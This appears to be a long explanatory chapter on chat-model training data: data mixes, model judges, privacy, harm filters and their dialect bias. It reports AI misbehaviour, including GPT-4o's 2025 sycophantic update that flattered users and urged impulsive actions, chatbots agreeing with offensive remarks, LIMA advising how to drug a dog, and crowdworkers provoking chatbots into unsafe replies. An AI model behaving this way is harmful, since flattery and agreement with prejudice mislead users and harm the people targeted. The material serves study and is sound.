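The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from longer conversations. LIMA was trained on 1,000 single-exchange examples, and 15 of its 42 replies in ten test conversations failed to do what the user asked. When the researchers retrained it with 30 longer dialogues added, only one of 46 replies failed. Thirty examples could hardly have taught the model to follow a conversation from scratch, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

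Larger sets did better in later tests. Chatterjee and colleagues fine-tuned the same five base models on LIMA's examples, a cleaned version of Alpaca, and 150,000 examples from Tülu 2, a mixed collection. With the usual loss, LIMA gave every model its lowest average on five benchmarks. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5 with LIMA, 52.5 with Alpaca and 54.1 with Tülu 2, while Mistral 7B scored 52.3, 53.2 and 63.7. These models were much smaller than LIMA's, and some of the benchmarks measure knowledge and reasoning rather than how much people like a reply. Both differences could help explain why Alpaca beat LIMA here but lost to it in Zhou and colleagues' comparison.

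Current open recipes use far more than 1,000 examples. Dolci Instruct, the mix for Olmo 3's chat model, has 2.15 million prompts, of which 14% come from WildChat and 0.3% from OpenAssistant. About 470,000 are logic puzzles and other reasoning problems with checkable answers, 329,000 concern coding, 270,000 mathematics and 228,000 tool use. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which reused the mix, puts its safety portion at 150,000 examples, compared with roughly 110,000 in the Olmo 3 team's own counts.

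To choose the proportions, Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned an older model, OLMo 2, on a base mix of 100,000 examples and then on the same mix with one kind of data added.

| Training data | Chat | Mathematics | Following exact instructions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mix | 5.8 | 6.6 | 61.7 | 23.2 |
| With WildChat | 19.2 | 6.9 | 59.7 | 23.2 |
| With mathematics | 5.4 | 14.2 | 54.0 | 18.3 |
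| With exact instructions | 5.5 | 7.9 | 74.1 | 14.6 |
| With safety | 6.8 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 14.0 |

Adding WildChat more than tripled the chat score but barely changed the mathematics score, while adding mathematical examples greatly improved mathematics but barely changed chat. Most additions also made the model worse at something else. LIMA showed that a few examples can teach a strong base model to respond in the style of an assistant, but a developer who also wants the model to follow instructions exactly, use tools and do better at mathematics seems to need data for each of these skills.

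The case for 1,000 examples is weakest on safety. LIMA's set included 13 harmful or hostile requests with full or partial refusals. The model replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a medicine and explained how to use it. Zhou and colleagues found that it handled open malice better than implied malice, and 13 examples could hardly cover the implied kind. A small set can also do harm if a few of its examples are bad.

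### Models as judges

Developers often use a language model to judge conversations, as some do with web pages. The judge receives a prompt, one or more replies, and instructions on what counts as good, and returns a grade or a preference. Developers can then keep the highest-graded examples, or use the better and worse replies for preference tuning.

Language models used as judges agree with people fairly well. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement on 50 pairs of replies, giving one point when two judges made the same choice and half a point when only one of them called a tie. Pairs of crowd workers scored 82%, and GPT-4 paired with a crowd worker scored 78%. A judge can score well on an average like this and still consistently prefer something other than quality.

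The most troublesome preference is for length. Ettinger and colleagues found that their GPT judge tended to choose longer replies, and that models trained on its choices became wordier. In the chat portion of their preference data, they therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. The same preference may explain some of the half-point gain in LIMA's quality test, since ChatGPT gave the grades and the quality filter had removed every answer under 1,200 characters.

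A model choosing between two options may also favour one because of its position, so Tice and colleagues asked every two-choice question in their study with the options in both orders. A developer can check a judge the same way and discard any preference that changes when the replies are swapped.

A judge may also favour replies that resemble its own. One way to check is to repeat the grading with different judges. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded 26 models with Claude Opus 4.6, then again with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order of the models hardly changed, which makes strong favouritism unlikely in that case, though this check would not reveal a bias that all three judges share.

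The same team used judges to search WildChat for messages likely to draw out flattery, false intimacy and similar behaviour. Running the best judge on all 1.4 million English prompts would have cost too much, so they filtered the prompts with a small open model, then a stronger one, and then the best judge. This left 1,047 candidates, which they reduced to 322 by removing duplicates and checking by hand. A cascade like this costs less, but it loses any relevant messages that the first judge wrongly discards.

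A better judge does not guarantee better data. When Ettinger and colleagues upgraded their judge and the models that wrote the replies, the resulting preference data made their model worse. They think the replies had all become good, so the judge was choosing between near-equals. Results improved once they included some replies from weak models and used the worst reply in each set as the bad example.

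### The flattering GPT-4o update

Asking users to rate replies, as ChatGPT does with its approve and disapprove buttons, may not avoid these problems. Users know better than any judge whether an answer helped them, but they may also approve of a reply because it agrees with them, as A probably would have done with B's "I agree".

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was too eager to please, a behaviour usually called *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

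The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward replies in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier chats, and its account doesn't report any test of how much each change contributed to the combined effect.

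OpenAI also relied on user approval to decide whether to release the model. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version, and the automated tests looked good too. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. It later called the decision to launch "the wrong call". The company finished the rollout on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions late on April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

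Ratings are still useful. As OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and a developer who ignored ratings would miss many real failures. But approval measures how a reply feels when the user reads it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That would help with advice that people later regret, but a user who never learns that the neighbours were innocent might remain satisfied. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model.

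Flattery remained common in later models. Huang and colleagues tested 26 models released up to September 2026 and found unsolicited praise in 54% of the relevant checks. They had deliberately collected messages to which at least one of three older models replied badly, so this is not an estimate of how often models flatter people in ordinary chats. Some developers have reduced failures across the wider set of behaviours tested. Grok models went from failing 67.3% of all checks to 13.8% in 19 months, while open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba stayed at around 60%.

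### The people in the data

Conversations with assistants contain more private information than most web pages because people write them for a single reader. Users ask for help with medical letters, job applications and arguments at home.

Developers have asked for permission in different ways. OpenAssistant's volunteers knew they were writing for a public dataset. WildChat's users had to accept, then confirm, an agreement on the collection, use and sharing of their data before they could chat. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from a test page where customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI might train on what they typed, and left out data from customers' finished products. A developer has to do less to give notice than to get agreement, and even less to rely on a setting that is on by default, because that setting includes everyone who never looks for it.

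Even carefully obtained consent is incomplete. WildChat's users received free access to GPT-4 in return, which may have made some of them less cautious. They could consent only for themselves, not for the colleagues or former partners they described. They also could not have known every way their messages would later be used. For example, Huang and colleagues' benchmark includes 322 opening messages from WildChat users, many of them about personal matters.

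Developers therefore try to remove personal details. Zhao and colleagues used Microsoft's Presidio, which finds and removes such details, along with name-recognition software and their own rules for phone numbers, email addresses, credit cards and links. They list ten languages that this covered, but WildChat has 68. If 50,000 conversations contained a phone number, a filter that caught 98% of them would still miss 1,000. Details other than names and numbers can also identify someone, such as a rare illness combined with the town where they teach.

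Linking a person's conversations can reveal more about them than the conversations do separately. For example, a user who mentioned an employer in one chat and a diagnosis in another may be easier to identify once the two are linked. WildChat replaces each user's IP address with a code, but the same address always gets the same code. Zhao and colleagues warned that researchers could use these codes to link one person's conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* later did this to study how people's habits change, though cautiously, because a code does not always match one person.

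A model may also memorise private details from its training data and repeat them to strangers. Exact recall of a phone number lowers the loss just as knowledge of a capital city does. If a reply in the training data contains a ten-digit number, a model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 23.0 on the number. If training raises those probabilities to 0.9, the loss falls to about 1.1, and the model will produce the whole number about 35% of the time when the same words lead up to it. Memorisation is more likely when the number appears repeatedly, which is another reason to remove duplicates. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts with long identical openings, took no more than 200 from any one user, and filtered their training prompts for personal details.

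Leaving the user's words out of the loss should reduce this risk, because most private details are in what users type. Some risk remains because the assistant's replies can repeat those details. When a user asks for a letter to a landlord, for example, the reply contains the name and address again, and the model trains on the whole reply.

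## What counts as harm in a conversation, and how filters look for it

Developers also filter conversations for harm, which is harder to define than dullness. A threat is harmful wherever it appears, but a reply such as "I agree" is harmful only because of the statement it answers.

### Direct harm, contextual harm and bad advice

*On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) separates harm that a reply does by itself from harm that depends on the message it answers. A threat or an insult does *direct harm*, because it is offensive after any message. A reply does *contextual harm* when it would be acceptable alone but not as an answer to the message before it. The paper's example is "I think so" in answer to a claim that all black people are violent.

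*On the Safety of Conversational Models: Taxonomy, Dataset, and Benchmark* divides contextual harm, where a reply is harmful because of the message it answers, into six categories. Two cover bad advice, in which a chatbot ignores a danger to the user or gives medical guidance without being qualified to. For five of the categories, the researchers collected about 11,500 pairs of messages and replies, mostly from Reddit, and left out any reply that was offensive by itself. They then trained classifiers to recognise the harmful replies, once with the message visible and once without it.

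The table gives their F1 scores. *F1* combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only if both are:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 73%.

| Category | Example | F1, reply alone | F1, with the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending the user | A user calls the bot a troll, and it answers "Aren't you?" | 63.0 | 85.2 |
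| Ignoring a risk | A user asks if suicide is the only way out, and the bot calls it a good option | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Unqualified advice | A user asks about a symptom of pneumonia, and the bot gives a medical answer | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Agreeing with something toxic | A user applauds an act of violence, and the bot agrees | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Biased opinion | A user mentions Cape Verde, and the bot bets that people there are lazy | 48.6 | 66.0 |
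| Continuing a sensitive topic | A user asks about a politician, and the bot calls him a liar | not tested | not tested |

The message helped in every category, but least with medical advice, which a classifier can often recognise from the names of drugs and illnesses. The high score for agreement should be treated with some caution because Sun and colleagues labelled that category with a program that detects agreement, so their classifier was partly learning to imitate another program. They labelled most of the other categories by hand. The classifier scored 80.9 for agreement even without the message, so agreeing words also seem to have been a strong clue to harm in this collection. They would be a poor clue in ordinary conversation, where people mostly agree about harmless things.

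The categories also depend on opinion. When three people judged whether a reply ignored a risk, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Under the rule on medical advice, even a correct answer counts as unsafe if it comes from a general chatbot, so the rule would forbid much of what people now ask assistants for.

Tools designed to detect direct harm did badly on these replies. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had an average F1 of 40.8 when given only the reply, compared with 50.8 for random labels. Adding the message being answered raised Perspective's score to 58.3, probably because many of the messages were toxic themselves.

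### People agree more with offensive comments

Contextual harm matters for training data because it is common in the forums developers took conversations from. In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured it with ToxiChat, a collection of 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019. They picked half the threads at random and the other half because a BERT-based classifier gave the last comment a probability of at least 0.7 of being offensive. Half of each group came from forums with a reputation for toxic content. DialoGPT and GPT-3 then each added a reply to every thread.

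Five crowdworkers read each thread and marked which comments were offensive and whether each comment agreed with, disagreed with or was neutral towards each earlier one. A comment counted as offensive, or as agreeing, if at least two of the five said so. Workers often differed about whether one comment agreed with another, but the combined labels reached an F1 of 0.94 for stance and 0.91 for offence when compared with a team member's careful labels on 40 threads.

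About 42% of people's replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. In an automated analysis of 5 million more threads, users were also about three times as likely to agree with offensive comments as with safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suggest that people avoid answering an offensive comment unless they share its view. If so, most Reddit users may well disapprove of such comments, but a model can't learn this from users who don't reply.

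The chatbots had learned a weaker version of the pattern. Both were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. DialoGPT's makers had removed Reddit threads containing phrases on a blocklist before training it, and it wrote 179 offensive replies in 2,000, compared with GPT-3's 389. Only 3.35% of DialoGPT's offensive replies, or about six, contained profanity, compared with 39.59% of GPT-3's and 66.47% of Reddit users'. DialoGPT's other offensive replies insulted people in ordinary words or agreed with somebody who had. The blocklist apparently reduced DialoGPT's profanity without stopping it from insulting people or agreeing with insults, although nobody trained a DialoGPT without the blocklist to confirm this.

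Facebook's BlenderBot was trained on Reddit and then on friendly conversations written by crowdworkers, but this did not prevent it from agreeing with offensive comments either. Baheti and colleagues gave BlenderBot, DialoGPT and a newly fine-tuned version of DialoGPT the same 250 threads, each ending in an offensive comment, and had people judge the replies.

| Model | Offensive replies | Replies that agree |
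|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 26.0% | 21.2% |
| BlenderBot | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 18.4% | 17.2% |

BlenderBot was the least offensive of the models tested but agreed most often, with openings such as "I know right?" Similarly, in an automatic test, fine-tuning DialoGPT on replies chosen only for safety cut the share of offensive replies from 29.6% to 16.0% but raised the share that agreed from 13.8% to 18.4%. Both shares fell when the training replies were neutral as well as safe. A developer who wants a model to stop agreeing with prejudice therefore has to select training replies that don't agree with it.

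### What is wrong with "I agree"

A's remark about the neighbours does direct harm because it accuses people of a crime because of where they come from. B's reply does contextual harm by agreeing. The crowdworkers who labelled ToxiChat would probably have marked B's reply as offensive, since they did so for 90.7% of Reddit replies that agreed with an offensive comment. A developer should therefore not train an assistant to give B's reply.

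A filter must read the two lines together to reach that decision. If it reads only B's line, it will keep the reply. If it deletes every exchange that contains a remark like A's, it will also delete those in which B questions the accusation. An assistant needs examples of B questioning it, because some users will say what A said. The original exchange is still useful for training a classifier if it is labeled "harmful".

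### Word lists, classifiers and model judges

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. It takes little compute and is easy to check, but the result depends heavily on the list. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) took sentences from Common Crawl that mention named people and ran them through two lists that developers and researchers have used. The most frequent matches for one list were sexual words such as "porn" and "nude". The most frequent matches for the other included "slave", "blacks" and the phrase "married to".

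A classifier can take the rest of the sentence into account. Many safety classifiers are encoders like BERT. Developers pretrain them to predict masked words, then fine-tune them on text that people have labelled to compute a probability of harm. To judge a reply in context, the classifier takes the message and the reply together as input, with a marker between them.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, built their classifiers this way. They trained encoders to fill in masked words in Reddit comments, then fine-tuned them on about 150,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and on smaller sets of offensive messages, some written by crowdworkers trying to fool an earlier classifier. On test messages written to fool a classifier in the same way, the new classifier had an F1 of 80.4, compared with 67.6 for an older BERT-based one trained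 on the same labelled data. Xu and colleagues think the masked training on Reddit explains most of the improvement. Training that needs no labels thus helps produce classifiers that label other text, although people's judgements still determine what those classifiers treat as harmful.

Baheti and colleagues' best safety classifier was a fine-tuned DialoGPT, a model pretrained on next-token prediction rather than masking. It read whole threads, while their BERT classifier read one comment at a time, so the comparison is weak evidence about which pretraining objective is better.

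The newest filters are model judges, often called *guard models*, which are language models fine-tuned to generate a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe" for a message or an exchange. They need more compute than a BERT-sized encoder, so for a large corpus a developer may train a small classifier to imitate a guard model's verdicts, as some do when filtering for quality.

Classifiers disagree with each other about as much as word lists do. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested three classifiers, including profanity-check, which developers had used on a well-known corpus, the Pile, and a small classifier from the makers of Dolma, the corpus behind the first OLMo models. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Quality filters cannot replace word lists or harm classifiers. One that favoured pages resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but kept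 about 90% of those the harm filters flagged.

### Filtering, provoking and replacing

Xu and colleagues compared several ways to use a safety classifier. They first used it to filter the Reddit conversations on which they pretrained small chatbots of 400 million parameters. The *utterance filter* dropped a training example if the classifier flagged either the reply or the conversation before it. The *author filter* dropped everything by any author with more than 12% of their posts flagged.

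They also tried replacing unsafe replies instead of deleting them, reasoning that a model that has never seen a hostile message might handle it badly, for instance by copying the user's insults. For half of the examples the classifier flagged, they kept the conversation and replaced the reply with a suggestion to talk about something else, such as paddleboarding. They deleted the other half to keep replies that change the subject from making up too much of the training data.

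After pretraining, the team also fine-tuned most of the models on friendly crowdworker conversations. They then had each model reply to Reddit conversations and counted how many replies a safety classifier flagged. As a rough measure of conversational quality, they calculated how much each model's words overlapped with real replies in friendly chats, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Pretraining data | Flagged after pretraining | Overlap | Flagged after fine-tuning | Overlap |
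|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 15.9% | 0.153 | not reported | not reported |
| Author filter | 11.1% | 0.157 | 6.4% | 0.184 |
| Utterance filter | 5.8% | 0.154 | 6.8% | 0.185 |
| Replaced replies | 0.05% | 0.072 | 13.2% | 0.187 |
| Replaced replies, in fine-tuning too | not applicable | not applicable | 0.2% | 0.186 |

Both filters made the pretrained model safer without reducing the overlap. The author filter was less effective, even though it kept only 30% of the data and the utterance filter kept 70%. Xu and colleagues point out that many otherwise inoffensive people sometimes write something toxic. If 12 of someone's 100 posts were flagged, the author filter would keep all 100, but one more flagged post would make it remove them all, including 87 harmless ones. After fine-tuning, the two filters gave nearly equal results.

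Replacement during pretraining nearly eliminated flagged replies at first, but the model changed the subject so often that its overlap with real replies halved. Ordinary fine-tuning then undid most of the benefit, raising the flagged share to 13.2%. Mixing many replacement examples into the fine-tuning data lowered that share to 0.2% and kept the overlap as high as with filtering.

For a harder test, the team asked crowdworkers to provoke chatbots into unsafe replies. At first many workers simply swore, which existing classifiers already caught. The team then suggested asking open questions about sensitive subjects, and the chatbots gave more unsafe replies even though the workers wrote fewer unsafe messages. The team collected 5,784 of these adversarial dialogues, using most to train a better classifier and keeping some for testing.

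On the test dialogues, the new classifier had an F1 of 80.8, while the best of the others scored 61.5. A version that could read only the latest message scored 78.3, so the difficult examples seem to have helped much more than the extra context. When Sun and colleagues later ran the new classifier on their own collection, where every label depends on the context, it scored only 66.5.

A developer can also leave the classifier running while people use the chatbot. It checks the user's message and the chatbot's reply, and if it flags either, the chatbot changes the subject. Xu and colleagues compared this with replacement in the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot. People judged each system's replies in 180 adversarial dialogues. Other people compared each system's ordinary conversations with those of the original BlenderBot, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time.

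| System | Acceptable replies when provoked | Chosen over the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| DialoGPT | 52.8% | 24% |
| BlenderBot pretrained again with replaced replies | 68.3% | 45% |
| BlenderBot fine-tuned with replaced replies | 75.6% | 46% |
| BlenderBot with a check for sensitive topics | 73.3% | 37% |
| BlenderBot with a standard safety classifier | 87.2% | 45% |
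| BlenderBot with the adversarially trained classifier | 94.4% | 47% |
| The same, also with the topic check | 96.6% | 51% |

Running a classifier during conversations protected users better than changing the training data did. Most of the protected systems were about as engaging as the original, since only the 24% and 37% results differ from an even split by more than chance could easily explain. The topic check alone was unpopular, probably because it changed the subject in 8% of replies during ordinary conversation, compared with 0.3% for the adversarially trained classifier. The 94.4% result may be somewhat inflated, because that classifier had trained on dialogues from the same collection as the test. Xu and colleagues did not run these human tests on the filtered 400-million-parameter models, so those models' safety under provocation is unknown.

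They also tried banning listed words while the chatbot wrote its replies. With the stricter of two lists, the share of replies to Reddit conversations that a classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 7.9%. As with DialoGPT, the model could still be offensive using permitted words. In one adversarial dialogue, a user said that old people were gross, and the original BlenderBot agreed. The version with the adversarially trained classifier gave a safer reply, suggesting a chat about the singer Gary Numan, but it did not challenge the remark.

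### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter can remove mostly harmless text if harm is rare. Suppose a developer has 10 million exchanges, 100,000 (1%) of them harmful, and a filter that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The filter would remove 90,000 harmful exchanges and 495,000 harmless ones.

| | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|
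| Harmful exchanges | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless exchanges | 495,000 | 9,405,000 |

The filter removes 585,000 exchanges, and only 15% of them are harmful. In general, if b is the share of exchanges that are harmful and f is the share of harmless exchanges that the filter flags,

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + f × (1 − b))

Published scores can hide this problem because researchers usually test classifiers on collections with many harmful examples. In Sun and colleagues' collection, where 45% of the replies are unsafe, the same imaginary filter would have a precision of 94%. For its precision to reach even 50% on the 10 million exchanges, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

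A second filter helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose one with the same error rates examines the 585,000 flagged exchanges, and the developer deletes only those that both filters flag. If the filters' errors are unrelated, the developer deletes 81,000 harmful exchanges and about 25,000 harmless ones, for a precision of 77%. In practice, filters often make the same errors because they were trained on similar labels.

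Losing 5% of the harmless exchanges at random would hardly matter to a developer with millions of them, but the loss matters much more when it mainly affects one group of people.

### Who bears the false alarms

Several studies have found that filters are especially likely to wrongly flag text by speakers of African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on about 25,000 tweets that crowdworkers had labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. It wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. A classifier trained on a different set of tweets wrongly called 26.0% and 4.5% abusive, respectively.

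Overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. The first classifier got 94.3% of tweets in African American English right, and 87.5% of the others. Crowdworkers had labelled most of the collection offensive, especially tweets in that dialect, so a classifier could score well on those tweets by calling nearly all of them offensive.

To find out whether the labels were biased, Sap and colleagues asked new workers to rate 1,351 tweets. Workers given no information about dialect judged tweets in African American English potentially offensive to somebody 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the likely dialect. Three-quarters of the workers were white, and some may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Still, the experiment suggests that part of the bias enters during labelling, before any model is trained. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language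 Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found systematic racial bias in all of them.

Word lists have the same fault. C4, the older web corpus, dropped any page containing a word from a list originally written to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this step and compared the two versions. They estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on tweets and census data.

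| Most likely dialect of the page | Removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other English | 7.2% |

A program trained on tweets may misjudge the dialect of some web pages, but those errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. After filtering, only 0.07% of C4's pages were in African American English.

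Of the identity terms that Dodge and colleagues checked, the list was most likely to remove pages containing words for sexual orientations, such as "gay" and "lesbian". In small samples of the removed pages, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither offensive nor sexual, including some about same-sex marriage. Only about 31% of all the removed pages were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science or law. The list deleted about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists on web text at all.

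Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the same list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Many of the removed mentions were of pornographic actresses, so some of the gap reflects what the list was meant to catch. The classifiers removed under 1% of mentions in every group, but they also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men.

### Whether newer filters do better

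Some classifiers still in use have the old bias against African American English. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used encoder classifier, and found that its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for text in African American English as for text in standard American English, and its score for hatred of an identity group was 8.8 times as high. A filter removes text only when the score passes a threshold chosen by a developer, and Ghimire argues that this seemingly neutral choice does more harm than the biased scores themselves.

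*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) is the best recent comparison of different kinds of filter. The researchers, two of whom work for a company that builds detection systems, tested a word list, an encoder classifier and three guard models in 11 languages. The harmless test cases were chosen to look like hate and included mentions of minorities, friendly swearing, and replies that quote a hateful remark to reject it. The hateful cases contained no slurs, swearing or open insults.

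| Filter | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Encoder classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

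The guard models missed far less hate in English than the word list or the encoder. PolyGuard missed almost none, but it flagged more harmless cases than any other filter. These false alarm rates would be much lower on ordinary text, because the cases are deliberately difficult. The guard models were also designed for a different task, judging requests to an assistant.

To compare the filters without depending on a threshold, Sabadin and colleagues calculated the chance that a filter scores a random hateful case above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. In English, the encoder scored 0.52, the small Qwen3Guard 0.73, the large one 0.84 and PolyGuard 0.87. Individual native speakers scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. Larger models filtered most languages better, but in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, no guard model scored above 0.59, although PolyGuard had trained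 on both languages.

The comparison covers languages, not dialects, so it does not settle whether guard models still penalise African American English. It does include some relevant English cases, in which people use a slur for their own group in a friendly or proud way. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 52% of these. In an earlier study, four older systems flagged between about 60% and 82% of them, so there has been some improvement.

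The small Qwen3Guard also flagged about 65% of the replies that quote or mention hate to oppose it. A developer who used it to clean a dialogue corpus could lose many of the examples that show an assistant how to answer somebody like Speaker A.

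## What removing harmful text does to a model

Even a perfect filter would not make every model safer, because the effect depends on why the developer removes the text. The developer may want to keep information out of the model, such as the details of a dangerous laboratory technique, or to prevent behavior such as insulting people or agreeing with a prejudice.

A common argument for removing harmful text, which applies to both aims, is that a model learns everything it can do from training, so it cannot learn a subject that the corpus doesn't cover. Training a finished model to refuse seems weaker, because the model still has the knowledge and somebody may find a way to extract it.

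Removing harmful text keeps a model from learning what that text teaches only if the filter finds nearly all of it, nobody can supply it later in a prompt or through further training, and the model cannot infer it from the text that remains. Real filters often fail the first condition. Facts often meet the third, since a model that has never read the result of an obscure experiment is unlikely to guess it. Behaviour is often easier to infer from other text. To agree with a speaker that the foreign neighbours must be thieves, a model only has to say "I agree", a common reply it will learn from pleasant conversations.

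### Toxic text and toxic output

Most tests of behaviour measure *toxicity*, meaning rude, hateful or abusive language as scored by a classifier. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested how easily the language models of the time produced it. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each in half and gave the first half to five models. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each half-sentence, up to 20 tokens long. The researchers counted a continuation as toxic if Perspective API, Jigsaw's scoring service, gave it at least 0.5 out of 1.

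Given harmless openings, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 48% of prompts, and GPT-3 did so for 50%. Most individual continuations were harmless. If every prompt had carried the same risk, 48% would correspond to about 2.6% of GPT-2's continuations being toxic, since 1 − (1 − 0.026)²⁵ is about 0.48. A popular chatbot writes far more than 25 replies, so at that rate it would still produce many toxic ones.

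Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. The table gives the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Version of GPT-2 | Harmless openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48% | 88% |
| With a list of banned words | 43% | 81% |
| Trained further on non-toxic web text | 23% | 59% |
| Trained further on toxic web text | 77% | 96% |

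Further training on non-toxic text reduced GPT-2's toxic output much more than banning words did, which suggests that a model's behavior depends on its training text. GPT-2 still produced plenty of toxic text afterward. But it had already been trained on a large collection of web pages, some of them toxic, so the experiment does not show how a model would behave if it had never been trained on such text.

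Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, came closer to testing that. They took a version of C4 made without its blocklist, scored every page for toxicity with Perspective, dropped those above a threshold and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. As expected, stricter filtering produced models that wrote less toxic text.

Removing harmful text also made the models worse on subjects unrelated to toxicity. After being fine-tuned to answer questions on those subjects, they did worse than a model trained on all the pages.

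| Pages removed | Data left | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Below 0.06 (the least toxic pages) | 92% | +1.7% |

Having less text to train on may explain some of the losses, as Longpre and colleagues note, but it can't explain all of them, because a quality filter that kept only 46% of the same corpus improved question answering by 0.7%. Which pages the filter removes seems to matter too. In the Pile, another corpus in the study, books contain more profanity and sexual content than most other sources but are also better written. Leaving out the books, about 7% of the data, reduced toxic output by 6.2% and question-answering performance by 2.7%.

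Filtering out toxic pages also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, even after fine-tuning on labelled examples. In every test, the model that recognised it best was the one whose developers had removed the least toxic pages instead of the most toxic. This is a problem for developers who want to build a safety classifier from the same base model, or who want an assistant to detect when a user is being cruel.

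The reduction in toxic output may also be overstated, because Longpre and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the models' output. A model could have learned to avoid the language that Perspective detects but still be able to insult people in ways that Perspective misses. DialoGPT, whose makers filtered its data with a blocklist, still produced insults that the blocklist missed.

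### Adding 4chan posts to the training data

Both of these studies mainly tested base models, but most people use post-trained models. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued that researchers should judge pretraining data by how the model turns out after post-training. They suspected that a model trained on some toxic text would be easier to correct.

The researchers trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on 20.1 billion tokens of C4. For some versions, they added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with few rules and a great deal of abuse, in proportions from 5% to 25%, in steps of 5%. The amount of clean text was the same for every version. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points, to reduce the effect of luck.

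Without any correction, the models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. On prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, the average toxicity score rose from 41.4 out of 100 for the clean model to 49.5 for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan text. On prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, it rose from 31.2 to 46.1.

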